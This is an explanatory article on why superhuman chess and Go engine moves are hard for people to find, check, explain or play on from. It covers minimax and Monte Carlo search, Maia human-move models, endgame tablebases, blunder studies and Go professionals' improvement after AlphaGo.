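# Engine moves that people cannot follow in chess and Go, and the case for simpler moves that are nearly as strong

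## How engines choose moves, and four ways a person can fail to follow

An engine is a program that chooses moves in a board game. Chess engines overtook people first. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, and by 2005 the best programs were clearly stronger than any human. Go engines followed in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol in a match that Go players remember most for AlphaGo's move 37, which professionals had not expected. People now use engines mainly as advisers, to prepare openings and review finished games. When an engine advises a person instead of playing a match, the person has to use the move it suggests. The strongest move may depend on a long line of play that this person could never have found and cannot continue. Another move in the same position is often almost as strong and much easier to handle.

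Chess is a game for two players, White and Black, on a board of 64 squares. A player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that no move can save it. Many games between good players end in a draw. In Go, the players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board wins. The first player has 20 possible opening moves in chess and 361 in Go.

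### How far ahead the engines are

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings gives an expected score per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. If the difference is d points, the stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), or 64% at 100 points and 91% at 400.

Magnus Carlsen leads the human rating list for December 2026 with 2804, 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura (ChessBase, *FIDE ratings*, 2026). Volunteers compile separate lists for engines by playing them against each other. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists the engine Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer Random chess and 3829 in Chess324, two variants that shuffle the pieces' starting squares. Its successor, Stockfish 19, was up to 44 points stronger in the Stockfish team's own tests.

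Subtracting Carlsen's 2804 from those figures doesn't reliably measure the engine's lead, because a rating only has meaning inside the pool of players who earned it, and neither list is tied to the human one. Even between two lists from the same testers, the same program's rating differs by 264 points. The subtraction would give a lead of about 1,000 to 1,300 points, and the formula would then give Carlsen one point in roughly 370 games or one in 1,700, depending on the list. The Stockfish developers call rating their engine on a human scale "almost impossible", since somebody would first have to play it long enough to get a few draws and wins. In 2020 they made a more concrete estimate, that version 11, on an ordinary four-core computer, could give the human champion a thousand times its own thinking time and score evenly.

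### Minimax

Engines get this strength from search, the examination of possible continuations before a move is chosen. The oldest method is minimax. Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has two replies to each. The engine gives each of the six resulting positions a number, positive if White stands better:

| White's move | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Value of the move |
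|---|---|---|---|
| A | +150 | −200 | −200 |
| B | +90 | +40 | +40 |
| C | +35 | +30 | +30 |

White wants +150, but Black chooses the reply and will pick −200. So each move is worth the lowest number in its row, and White plays the move with the highest value, which is B at +40. A deeper search does the same for White's answers to Black's replies, then Black's answers to those, always taking the maximum on White's turns and the minimum on Black's.

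The table also shows how an engine saves work. If it has already found that B is worth +40 and then finds the −200 in row A, it can reject A without checking Black's other reply, because Black will never let White do better than −200 there. This method is called alpha-beta search, and the engine still chooses the same move as it would by checking every reply.

Modern engines cut much more than that, at some risk. According to the Stockfish developers, plain minimax would get a fast computer about 8 to 10 half-moves deep (a half-move is one move by one player). Stockfish goes far deeper by discarding moves that look poor, searching other doubtful ones only briefly, and extending lines that look important, such as those with checks. At a nominal depth of 50, Stockfish 15.1 examined about 1.5 moves per half-move on average, in positions where the rules usually allow 20 to 40. Because it skips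 so much, it sometimes misses a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found. Its evaluation is a very good estimate, but it is not a proof unless the engine has found a forced win.

The way Stockfish scores the positions at the ends of its lines has changed too. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) described the engine in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, it used rules in which human experts had assigned values to the pieces and their placement. It now uses a small neural network, which a player can't read as they could have read the old rules.

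### Search with policy and value networks

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It searches differently, using a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability of being chosen, and a value network, which estimates the expected result of a position. In practice, one network with two outputs does both. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine with the same design.

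These engines use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up its tree one visit at a time. Each visit starts at the current position and runs down the tree to a position that the search has not examined yet. The value network scores that position, and the score goes back up the line into the running average of every move that led there. At each step down, the engine takes the move with the highest total under a rule that Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, sets out:

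Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(ΣN(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here s is the position and a the move. Q is the average score of the move so far, P its probability from the policy network, N the number of visits it has had, and c a constant that sets how much the search explores. The sum runs over all the moves in the position.

In an example with c = 1 and 100 visits so far, move X has an average of 0.60, a probability of 0.6 and 80 visits, so its total is 0.60 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.67. Move Y has an average of 0.55, a probability of 0.3 and 16 visits, so its total is 0.55 + 0.3 × 10/17, or about 0.73. Y therefore gets the next visit. Its bonus shrinks as it gets more visits, so it keeps getting them only if its average holds up. When time runs out, the engine normally plays the move with the most visits.

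A move that the policy network gives a one-in-a-thousand chance would have a bonus of 0.01 at this point, so the search may hardly explore it. This is how these engines handle the 361 possible first moves in Go. In training, the policy network learns to predict which moves the search will favor, and the value network learns to predict who will win. Neither network produces a reason for a move, so a player who wants to know why the engine chose it has only a probability, an average evaluation and a visit count to go on.

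### What an engine prints

Chess engines report their results in much the same form, whichever way they search. lucidar.me's *How to use Stockfish in command line* shows Stockfish's output for the starting position. At depth 10, after searching 977 positions in two milliseconds, Stockfish gives a score of 28 centipawns for White and a line of eleven half-moves that starts with each side pushing its king's pawn two squares. This line is the principal variation, the sequence of moves that the engine rates best for both sides. In the table above, it would be B followed by Black's second reply.

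Users can also have an engine print a ranked list of moves, each with its own evaluation and line. This is where a user would look for an alternative to the top move. Time spent on the second and third moves is lost to the first, and the Stockfish developers advise against the list for anyone who wants only the strongest move.

A centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn, so +100 means that White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn. Lichess, a free chess site with a very large public archive of games, converts centipawns to winning chances with a formula that simplifies to:

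Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × centipawns))

An evaluation of 0 centipawns gives 50%, +100 gives about 59% and +300 about 75%. Since equal positions often end in draws, the figure is better read as an expected score than as a probability of winning. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so losing 300 centipawns from an equal position lowers the figure from 50% to 25%, while dropping from +900 to +600 lowers it from about 96% to 90%.

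Lichess fitted the curve to games among players rated about 2300 on its own scale, which is strong, since only a tenth of the site's players were above 2000 in 2020. Grandmasters in slow games convert advantages more often than the curve predicts, as *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* points out, and club players in fast games convert them less often. Stockfish uses its own scale, on which +100 means that the engine would win half its games from that position against an equal copy of itself.

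Even within one group of players, positions with nearly the same engine evaluation can have different results. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) studied 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 evaluates within 10 centipawns of zero, comparing the results of human games from them with what the players' ratings predicted. One side typically scored about two percentage points better than predicted, and these differences largely reappeared when Park measured them again on a separate set of accounts. Some of the difference may come from who chooses to play those openings, but the Lichess formula gives practically the same figure for all 1,661 positions.

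### Finding, checking, explaining, playing on

When a player says "I can't follow that move", they may mean one of four things. They may be unable to find the move unaided. Even after seeing the move, they may be unable to check that it holds up against every sensible reply. They may be unable to explain it with a reason that would also help in other positions. Or they may be unable to play on well after it.

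An endgame from a programming tutorial, *Writing a Universal Chess Interface (UCI) Client in Java* (2021), shows that these can occur separately. The board's columns are lettered a to h, and its rows are numbered 1 to 8. White's king is in the corner on h1, and White's rook is on e6. Black has a king on f4, a rook on d2 and a pawn on e4, is four pawns behind, and is to move. Within 40 milliseconds, Stockfish reports a checkmate in three that starts with moving the king to g3.

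A beginner who looks only at checks and captures will miss the king move to g3, because it is neither. The natural try, a rook check on d1, lets White's king escape to g2 or h2. But once someone points out the king move, the same beginner can explain that Black's king on g3 guards both squares, so the rook check will be mate. The idea works against cornered kings in general.

Verifying the move takes a little more care, because White has two ways to delay mate by a move. In the principal variation, White's rook takes the pawn on e4 so that it can block the check on e1, where Black captures it with mate. White can also put the rook on d6, a defence that the printed line omits. Black must then take the rook and give mate a move later. A player who has only memorised the engine's line will give check on d1 anyway, and White's rook will capture Black's. To verify a move, a player therefore has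 to answer the replies that the principal variation leaves out, and playing on requires doing so at the board with the clock running. A careful beginner can manage both in this position.

White's first move shows almost the opposite pattern. Anyone can find the two-square advance of the king's pawn, and primers explain that it takes space in the centre and lets the bishop out. But nobody can check whether it is better than the same advance by the queen's pawn.

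Each of the four abilities needs its own kind of test. To test finding, an experimenter shows people a position and asks for a move. To test checking, the experimenter supplies the move and asks for a refutation, if there is one. To test an explanation, the experimenter sees whether it improves people's choices in new positions. The only real test of playing on is to let people play. Doing well on one test is weak evidence of the other abilities.

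### Near-best moves and simpler moves

A near-best move is one whose evaluation is within a small margin of the best move's. There is no agreed margin, so it has to be stated. In the toy tree, C is 10 centipawns behind B, which near equality is a loss of 0.9 percentage points on the Lichess curve.

A move is simpler for a player if that player can find the continuations that matter after it. This is separate from the move's strength, and a near-best move can easily be harder to handle than the best one. Suppose that B keeps its +40 only if White finds one awkward follow-up and otherwise drops to −300, while C keeps +30 after any sensible continuation. The Lichess curve converts +40 to 53.7%, −300 to 24.9% and +30 to 52.8%. A player who finds the follow-up nine times in ten can expect 50.8% from B, less than from C. B is better only for a player who finds it at least about 97 times in 100.

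That player exists, and B is the right advice for them. Whether a move is simpler therefore always depends on who is playing. The king move to g3 is simple for anyone who knows how a rook mates a cornered king and baffling to somebody who learned the rules last week, though the position and the evaluation are the same for both. As Lichess puts it, Stockfish can judge whether moves are sound but "can't tell us how difficult it is to find them". Researchers have still tried to estimate difficulty from engine output, for instance from the gap between the engine's best and second-best moves, but it is more direct to predict what people will play.

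### Maia and other human models

A human model is a network trained on human games to predict the move a player of a given rating will make. The best-known ones are the Maia family. For the first Maia, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained AlphaZero's type of network on Lichess games between people instead of games the program played against itself. They also switched off the search, so the policy network alone predicts the move. They trained nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each.

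Most sites produce opponents for beginners by weakening a strong engine, but weakened engines imitate people poorly. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) reports that versions of Stockfish with limited search depth matched the human move 35 to 40% of the time, and that even the weakest version predicted 1900-rated players better than 1100-rated ones. Maia reached about 52%, and each version did best near the rating it had trained on. It also predicted the exact move in more than a quarter of gross blunders, such as leaving the queen to be taken. Weak players' mistakes are therefore partly predictable, and a model can estimate which continuations a given player is likely to miss.

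*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that covers all levels. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which keeps that design but uses a more capable network. It was trained on Lichess blitz games (a few minutes per player) from January 2023 to July 2025, resampled so that weak and strong players count equally. Its input is the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings. The model represents a rating as a blend of a learned "weak" pattern at 0 and a "strong" one at 5000, so a 1500 rating is 70% weak and 30% strong.

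Maia-3 outputs a probability for every move, and probabilities of a win, draw and loss. Its most probable move matched the human's in 57.1% of 884,049 test positions, against 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. No model will get near 100%, because the same person may play differently in the same position. The model learned the win, draw and loss probabilities from the results of human games, so they estimate a position's human value, which is the expected result if a player of a given rating, rather than an engine, plays on from it. A player choosing between B and C in the example would want this value. However, it describes blitz, and a player with an hour to think may well find what a blitz player misses.

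Maia-3 is also less reliable for the very strongest players. Carlson supplemented its predictions with Stockfish's evaluations of the moves it rated most likely. For players rated 2500 to 2800 on Lichess, the fit to their actual moves improved by less than 1%. In blitz games by players above 3000, the share of correctly predicted moves rose from 60.1% to 66.1%, presumably because these players calculate things that a network without search misses.

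## Chess endgame databases: perfect moves without reasons

Programmers have worked out the exact result of every chess position with at most seven pieces, counting the kings, so nobody has to rely on an engine's evaluation or a human model's forecast for these positions, both of which are estimates. The results are stored in tablebases. Each tablebase covers every position with a given small set of pieces, such as king and queen against king and rook, and gives the outcome if neither side makes a mistake. Long before engines overtook the world champion, tablebases produced moves that strong players could not dispute or understand.

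### Working backwards from checkmate

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, built an early tablebase at Bell Laboratories in the 1970s, covering king and queen against king and rook. His program worked backward from the checkmates, whereas engines search forward from a position. Friedel (2018) relays Thompson's explanation of the method in *How God plays chess*.

First the program lists every legal position, once with White to move and once with Black. It gives the mark 0 to every position in which Black is checkmated. It then takes back one White move from each of these and marks the resulting positions 1, because White can mate there in one half-move. Next it looks for positions with Black to move in which every legal move leads to a position that already has a mark, and marks them 2. It repeats the last two steps until it finds nothing new to mark. The same procedure finds Black's wins,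 and the remaining positions are draws.

The simpler ending of king and queen against king shows the steps:

| Mark | To move | White king | White queen | Black king | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Black | c6 | d7 | d8 | Checkmate |
| 1 | White | c6 | h7 | d8 | The queen mates on d7 |
| 2 | Black | c6 | h7 | c8 | The king can go only to b8 or d8, and the queen then mates on b7 or d7 |
| 3 | White | d5 | h7 | c8 | The king goes to c6 |

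Queen against rook has 1.9 million positions, and a mainframe took half a day to process them. It marked more than 1.7 million with the number of half-moves the game would last until the side with the queen gave mate or won the rook. The highest number was 61, so that side needs at most 31 moves of its own.

Each mark follows from lower marks and the rules of the game, so the whole table is a proof, although a programming error could still make it wrong. The only way Michie and Hayes-Michie knew to validate such a database was to build a second one from scratch and compare the two (*Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, 1988).

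Any player can explain the king move in the last row. From c6, the king protects the queen on both squares where it will give mate. The program never used that reason, and the table contains only the number 3. In a harder ending, the table contains the same kind of number, but there may be no short reason for the move. The marks also don't show how hard a position is to play. Friedel reports that in drawn positions, Thompson's program made no attempt to win and would even give up its queen for a rook, since the result was a draw either way.

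### Masters against the queen-and-rook database

Players had known since the 18th century that the queen wins, and most masters thought it easy. At a computing congress in Toronto in 1977, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, tried many times to win with the queen against Thompson's database, but never did. They wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence. Thompson could not explain them, and the program was no help because its database contained only positions and moves. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, described the scene in a report that van Emden and Vellino quote at length in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*.

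Other players did no better. The grandmaster Walter Browne started from one of the two positions that need all 31 moves and could not win within 50. Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov tried together, in a hurry, in a tournament press room, and laughed at the computer's defence. ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, a later version of Friedel's article, adds the story of a young man who bet a dollar that he could beat the database. He then fetched Artur Yusupov, one of the world's best players, to do it for him, but Yusupov also failed.

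Masters do win this ending against people, who usually go wrong somewhere when defending. Viktor Korchnoi made the young Kasparov play it out in a match game in 1983, and Kasparov needed ten more moves to win. The database always played the moves that delayed defeat longest, which led to defensive set-ups that earlier writers had overlooked.

The masters could also learn. Browne studied the ending, played again later the same month from a different position, and captured the rook on the 50th move. Peter Leko, a future challenger for the world title, failed to beat the computer at 14 while staying at Friedel's house. By breakfast he had worked out a method in his head while lying in bed, and he then beat the computer flawlessly. These are anecdotes, but they fit what endgame books now teach. The attacker breaks down a series of defensive lines, each nearer the edge of the board, and has to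 know only a few surprising moves in advance, such as a queen retreat from what looks like a dominating square.

### Wins that take hundreds of moves

The moves get much stranger with six pieces. In 1991 Lewis Stiller computed the ending of rook and knight against two knights and found that the stronger side wins 78% of the positions. In the longest win, White needs 243 moves to force a decisive capture and 262 to give mate. According to ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions*, only one first move wins, king to e6, although the two sides' pieces are not in contact and nothing is under threat. "Only the chess god Caissa knows why," Helmut Conrady wrote of it. For dozens of moves White seems to make no progress, or hems in the black knights and then lets them out again.

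Friedel once tested whether the world's best analysts could at least see progress in such a win. He was visiting Kasparov's training camp, where four of them were helping Kasparov prepare for a world championship. Friedel took two positions from the middle of a 200-move win. White had to find eight exact moves to get from one to the other. He asked the analysts only which position came first. After a few minutes, according to ChessBase, the team laughed and said that nobody could know, because the two looked equivalent. They couldn't see what the eight moves had achieved together, so they couldn't have explained any of them.

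The longest known forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves. Nobody has yet solved all positions with eight, but in 2021 Marc Bourzutschky found one in which the winning side needs 584 moves just to reach a decisive capture, a promotion or mate. In over-the-board play, the defender can escape most such losses by claiming a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. In official correspondence chess, that rule no longer applies to tablebase positions, and since 2014 players have been able to claim a win from the tablebase without playing or understanding the winning moves.

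### A specialist studies two bishops against a knight

Leko's night of thought was enough for a four-piece ending. John Roycroft, the editor of the endgame magazine *EG*, tested how far study could take a person with five pieces. He was a strong player below master level and a leading authority on endgames. In an earlier test he had played the four-piece ending of rook against knight without a mistake. For the new test he chose two bishops against a knight, which has about 250 million positions. Players had considered it a draw since 1851, when Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive formation that seemed to hold. Thompson's database showed in 1983 that the bishops nearly always win.

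The experiment had two parts. From October 1984 Roycroft studied the ending with any aid he liked except the database, though he could use twelve lines of play it had already produced. He then played against it. In the second part he had unlimited access to the database, so he could enter any position and get all the best moves and the number of moves still to go. He then played again. Roycroft could not master the whole ending, and Michie and Hayes-Michie sum up the result as "at least partial mastery".

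His own description of one of the longest wins shows where the difficulty lay. He divided it into five phases:

1. White frees a trapped king or bishop, which may take a dozen moves.
2. White slowly drives the black king from the centre, and Black sets up the Kling and Horwitz formation (about 14 moves).
3. White reaches one of only four known positions that force the black king out of the formation for good (about eight moves).
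4. For more than 20 moves Black seems always about to escape. Roycroft found this phase in no textbook and wrote of its "excruciating slowness and mystery".
5. Black loses the knight (about 12 moves).

Four of the phases have a goal that a player could aim for at the board, but the fourth phase, which is the longest, has almost none.

Michie and Hayes-Michie then studied queen against two bishops, which they expected to be harder still. With Roycroft, they sent a perfect 71-move win to 13 masters and endgame experts and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied, all on condition of anonymity. Michie and Hayes-Michie attributed the silence to awe, though some of the others may just have been busy. One of the three saw no phases in the win. Another compared the queen to a sheepdog driving sheep into a pen. The third divided the win into phases but asked whether they were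 "really there" or whether people invent them, since the best players can foresee barely a tenth of such a win. He added that a player does not need the shortest win, only some organised procedure, and suspected that this ending might not have one.

He did learn from the database that the queen wins unless Black reaches one particular formation, which analysts had known about since the 1760s. A player who knows this will keep playing for a win where he might once have agreed to a draw, and will know which formation to prevent.

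### The human window

Michie offered a general explanation of why some perfect methods are useless to people. At one extreme, a program can play an ending perfectly by storing the best move for every position and looking it up. At the other, it can store only the rules and search every line to the end. A person could carry out the first method with a printed table the size of a phone book, but would learn nothing about why a move is good. The second method is easy to understand, but nobody can carry it out, because human short-term memory fails after a few layers of moves and replies. Other methods fall between these extremes and need a moderate amount of both memory and calculation. Michie called the range of methods that people can both understand and carry out the "human window."

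His worry extended beyond chess. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put computers in charge of a rolling mill and kept its operators on as supervisors. The operators could not understand what the computers were doing. At first they intervened when the computers were working well, and once they had learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they should have.

van Emden and Vellino argue that cost alone should push programs towards the window. They compare programs for queen against rook by the memory and the processing each one needs. Starting from pure search, storing some results saves a great deal of processing at first, and then less and less. Starting from the full table, compression saves a great deal of memory at first, and then less and less. A program in the middle can therefore avoid most of the cost of both extremes. Some invented figures show the effect, if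 one unit of memory costs as much as one step per second:

| Program | Memory | Steps per second | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search every line to the end | 100 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,100 |
| Rules choose a subgoal, then a short search | 2,000 | 50,000 | 52,000 |
| Rules choose a move for each class of positions | 50,000 | 2,000 | 52,000 |
| Look up every position | 4,000,000 | 1 | 4,000,001 |

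Only the two programs that need few resources work with something like ideas. A subgoal might be to drive the enemy king to the edge, and the positions in a class must share features that can be stated in a rule. Van Emden and Vellino think concepts reduce the resources a program needs.

The argument has gaps, one of which van Emden and Vellino concede. Any computer on sale can now hold the whole queen-and-rook table, so memory is no longer a reason to choose a method in the middle for this ending. It is still a reason in the full game, where a complete table would need about 10^50 entries. But moderate use of memory and processing doesn't guarantee that people can use a method. Stockfish is a compromise between the two extremes, and no player can read its neural network or carry out its search. Van Emden and Vellino leave neural networks aside because it is unclear how to measure them on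 the same scales. At most, the argument shows that a method people can use must lie somewhere in the middle, not that every ending has one.

Michie and Hayes-Michie hoped that programs could find the missing concepts. They gave a program called CIGOL two illegal positions from the ending of king and rook against king, in which the kings stood on neighbouring squares. The user rejected the program's first rule as too broad. CIGOL then invented a relation that linked rank 4 to rank 5 and rank 5 to rank 6, which the user named "adjacent". The program had formed a real concept from raw positions, but an elementary one that children learn in their first chess lesson.

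### What makes people blunder

With tablebases, researchers can also measure human error exactly. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, call a move a blunder if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that only delays a win doesn't count. They took all positions with at most six pieces from about 200 million amateur games on an internet chess server and a million tournament games by the world's strongest players. After excluding positions that were already lost, they had 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players. For the amateurs, they focused on games with three minutes per player.

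Their measure of difficulty is very simple. If a position has n legal moves and b of them are blunders, its blunder potential is b/n, the chance that a random move would be a blunder. Real players do much better than chance, and a formula with one parameter describes roughly how much:

blunder rate = b / (c × (n − b) + b)

Here c is how many times more likely a player is to choose a particular sound move than a particular blunder. The best fit was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. When half the available moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 6% for amateurs and 1% for top players. When nine in ten moves are blunders, the rates rise to 38% and 8%.

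The position affected the error rate more than the player's rating did. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, a 0.2 increase in blunder potential raised the error rate by more than a 600-point increase in rating lowered it. Players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

Anderson and colleagues then trained a program to predict blunders in a set of amateur decisions, half of which were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 55% of the time using only the players' ratings, 53% using only the time left on the clock, and 73% using only blunder potential. A fuller description of the position gave 75%, and adding ratings and time did not improve that. In an online quiz, 720 chess players had to say in which of two positions White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with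 79% for the program.

Skill still matters. A player rated 1800 nearly always beats one rated 1200, because small differences on each move add up over a game. When Anderson and colleagues held the position fixed, ratings predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. Blunder potential is also a crude measure, since it counts giving away the queen for nothing the same as a tempting mistake. Still, someone who wants to make fewer mistakes in an ending may gain more by choosing easier positions than by becoming a slightly stronger player.

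### When a slower win is good enough

In a solved position, all winning moves have the same value, so a player can choose an easier, longer route that they understand, as long as the fifty-move rule leaves enough moves to finish. Queen against rook needs at most 31 moves, which leaves at least 19 to spare. In one game between grandmasters, Hannes Stefánsson wasted four moves with one queen move and three with a king move soon after, but still beat Karsten Müller. Two bishops can need 66 moves to win a knight, so from the worst positions even perfect play exceeds the fifty-move limit. The international chess federation allowed 75 moves for this ending from 1988 to 1992, which left nine to spare, and then went back to fifty.

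A player cannot choose a slower route when only one move keeps the win. Anderson and colleagues found that positions with exactly one blunder and positions with exactly one sound move are both especially common in real games. Many positions with only one sound move are easy, for example when there is only one way to recapture a piece, but the 262-move win contains hard ones. Eleven of White's first fourteen moves are the only ones that win, and so are all ten from move 125 to move 134.

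The blunder formula gives a rough idea of what such a stretch demands. Suppose a player has to get through ten positions with 20 legal moves each, and the chances on each move are independent:

| Winning moves in each position | Amateur keeps the win | Top player keeps the win |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 52% | 91% |
| 1 of 20 | About 1 in 3,600 | 18% |

The 18% is probably far too high for the rook-and-knight ending, because the formula comes from ordinary games, where the only move is often obvious. A player who knows no reason for any of the ten moves can do little more than guess or look them up.

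## Go professionals after AlphaGo's move 37

Nobody can build a tablebase for a full-sized Go board, so a professional who doubts an engine's move cannot look up whether it is correct. When AlphaGo surprised players with move 37 in 2016, they could only argue about it. From 2017 they could experiment with strong engines themselves, and tournament records show how their play changed.

### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

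AlphaGo played move 37 in the second of its five games against Lee Sedol, in Seoul in March 2016. Lee, as White, had a stone on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo put a black stone diagonally next to it on the fifth line, a move called a shoulder hit. A shoulder hit presses the white stone towards the edge, so White gets territory along the side and Black gets influence over the centre. The further the shoulder hit is from the edge, the more territory White gets.

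Go teachers tell children to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project. Silver remembered players being so shocked that they suspected the operator had misplaced the stone. In *What was so great about move 37*, a LessWrong discussion, a viewer recalls that Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere more sensible. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. In DeepMind's London office, the colleague explaining the game stopped short, and the staff, some of whom had helped write AlphaGo, spent the next hour or two guessing at its plan.

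After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo some months earlier, said that "no experienced human player would ever have played it" (Google Arts & Culture). But Google gave the same estimate for Lee's move 78 in game four, which won him his only game of the match. So people do occasionally find such moves, and the estimate measures only how unusual a move is, not how good it is.

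Google DeepMind explains that AlphaGo learned first from thousands of expert games and then from playing against itself. Its policy network could therefore estimate how likely a human was to play a given move. A low estimate delays a move in the search but does not exclude it. Under the selection rule for Monte Carlo tree search, with c = 1, an unvisited move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of 0.001 after 100 visits to the position and 0.1 after a million. The bonus eventually grows large enough for the search to visit the move, and further visits then depend mostly on the move's average score. AlphaGo presumably came to prefer move 37 in roughly this way.

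### How later engines rate the move

KataGo is an open-source engine that many professionals now study with. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it entirely on games against itself, so its policy network predicts what its own search will favour rather than what people will play. KataGo's main developer reports on LessWrong that a recent network gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search. In an early KataGo analysis, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the engine would have made one other exchange first and then played move 37.

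The evaluation of the game hardly changes at move 37 or over the next two or three moves. According to the developer, both players had other moves that were about equally good. AlphaGo could have played a move that every professional in the room understood and given up almost nothing.

Move 37 did not depend on a long forced line either. The developer says that the sensible continuations and the shapes they produce are obvious to a Go player. The difficulty is judging whether those shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, which neither people nor engines can calculate. A professional could carry on quite well after move 37 but had no way to check or explain it, whereas in the 262-move chess win anyone with the database could check each move but nobody could have carried on without it.

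Silver says that move 37 is "part of Go knowledge now", but the KataGo developer doubts that anyone can put that knowledge into words. He thinks professionals who would consider the move today have changed their intuition by practising with engines and watching others who do. He also thinks most verbal explanations would only stop people from asking further questions.

He also thinks that engines are furthest ahead of people in this kind of judgement and weakest at calculating sharp tactics. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, holds a similar view. In *Go Lives*, Lantz interviewed him about a three-game match in 2026 between KataGo and Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, who received a two-stone handicap in each game. Morse thought that Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, but had trouble at the end of a calculation, when he had to decide which of two quite different, good-looking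 positions was better for him.

### Why AlphaGo gave away points when it was ahead

Some of AlphaGo's other moves puzzled people because they looked lazy. When it was ahead, it would pass up a few points that any professional would have taken. Its training rewarded a win by half a point as much as a win by 30, so it chose the move with the highest chance of winning.

People count points because they can't compute a winning chance at the board, and a larger lead is usually safer. The two aims conflict when the larger lead comes with more complications. In the following example, the final margin varies around the expected lead on a bell curve, and the typical swing is its standard deviation. All the leads and swings are invented:

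| Move | Expected lead | Swing between engines | Engine wins | Swing between professionals | Professional wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the position | 1.5 points | 0.5 points | 99.9% | 6 points | 60% |
| Keep fighting | 10 points | 5 points | 98% | 12 points | 80% |

The engine is right to settle the position, but a professional who copied it would win less often, because a lead of 1.5 points is safe only for someone who makes almost no mistakes in the rest of the game. If settling left so few points undecided that the professional's swing fell to one point, the same lead would win 93% of the time, and settling would be right for both. A slack move is therefore simpler for a person only if it removes the complications that person would get wrong.

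It can also hide the state of the game from spectators. According to the American Go E-Journal, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said that AlphaGo's evaluation had strongly favoured it from the middle of game two, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. KataGo estimates the score as well as the chance of winning and takes both into account, so it tends to play for a win by several points rather than by half a point. Morse says players took to KataGo partly because they can compare its point estimates with their own counting.

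Shin Jinseo deliberately gave away points in his 2026 match against KataGo. His handicap was worth about 18.5 points. He lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points, so he gave up only about seven points in that game. Morse says Shin controlled most of these losses, accepting slightly worse moves to simplify the rest of the game. In the second game, he perfectly played a very complicated corner sequence that he had memorised from KataGo's own analyses. It filled the whole corner, leaving less of the board where he could go wrong. KataGo was playing with some of its handicap settings turned down, so the result probably overstates how well he did. Still, his way of using a lead worked against an opponent that no human can beat without a handicap.

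### Professional moves from 1950 to 2021

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of what professionals learned. It covers more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each human move, KataGo also chose a move and estimated the winning chance after both. The quality of the human move is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move would win 52% of the time and the player's 49%, the quality is 97.

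The quality of professionals' moves barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. After adjusting for the player and the move number, average quality rose by about 0.6 percentage points for most moves and 1.1 points for novel moves. A novel move is the first in a game to make its sequence differ from every earlier game in the collection. Before 2016, novel moves were 0.6 points worse than other moves, but afterwards the difference was less than 0.1 points. Novel moves also came earlier in the game after the change.

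*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) found a similar improvement using a different engine, Leela Zero. The study examined the first 30 moves of 25,033 games from 2015 to 2019. Before February 2017, when the first public program stronger than the best humans came out, the average professional move gave a winning chance 2.47 percentage points lower than the engine's choice. Afterwards the gap was about 0.76 points smaller. Errors that lowered the winning chance by ten points or more also became rarer, and the worst mistake in a game shrank by four to seven points.

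Because a rise over time could have other causes, such as better training in general, Choi and colleagues compared countries. In 2016 and 2017, people in China and South Korea searched for AlphaGo about twenty times as often as people in Japan, relative to all searches. Before the release, players in the three countries were about equally good by this measure. Afterward, the Chinese and South Koreans improved 0.23 to 0.32 points more than the Japanese. Japanese players also had access to the programs, so the comparison probably understates the effect.

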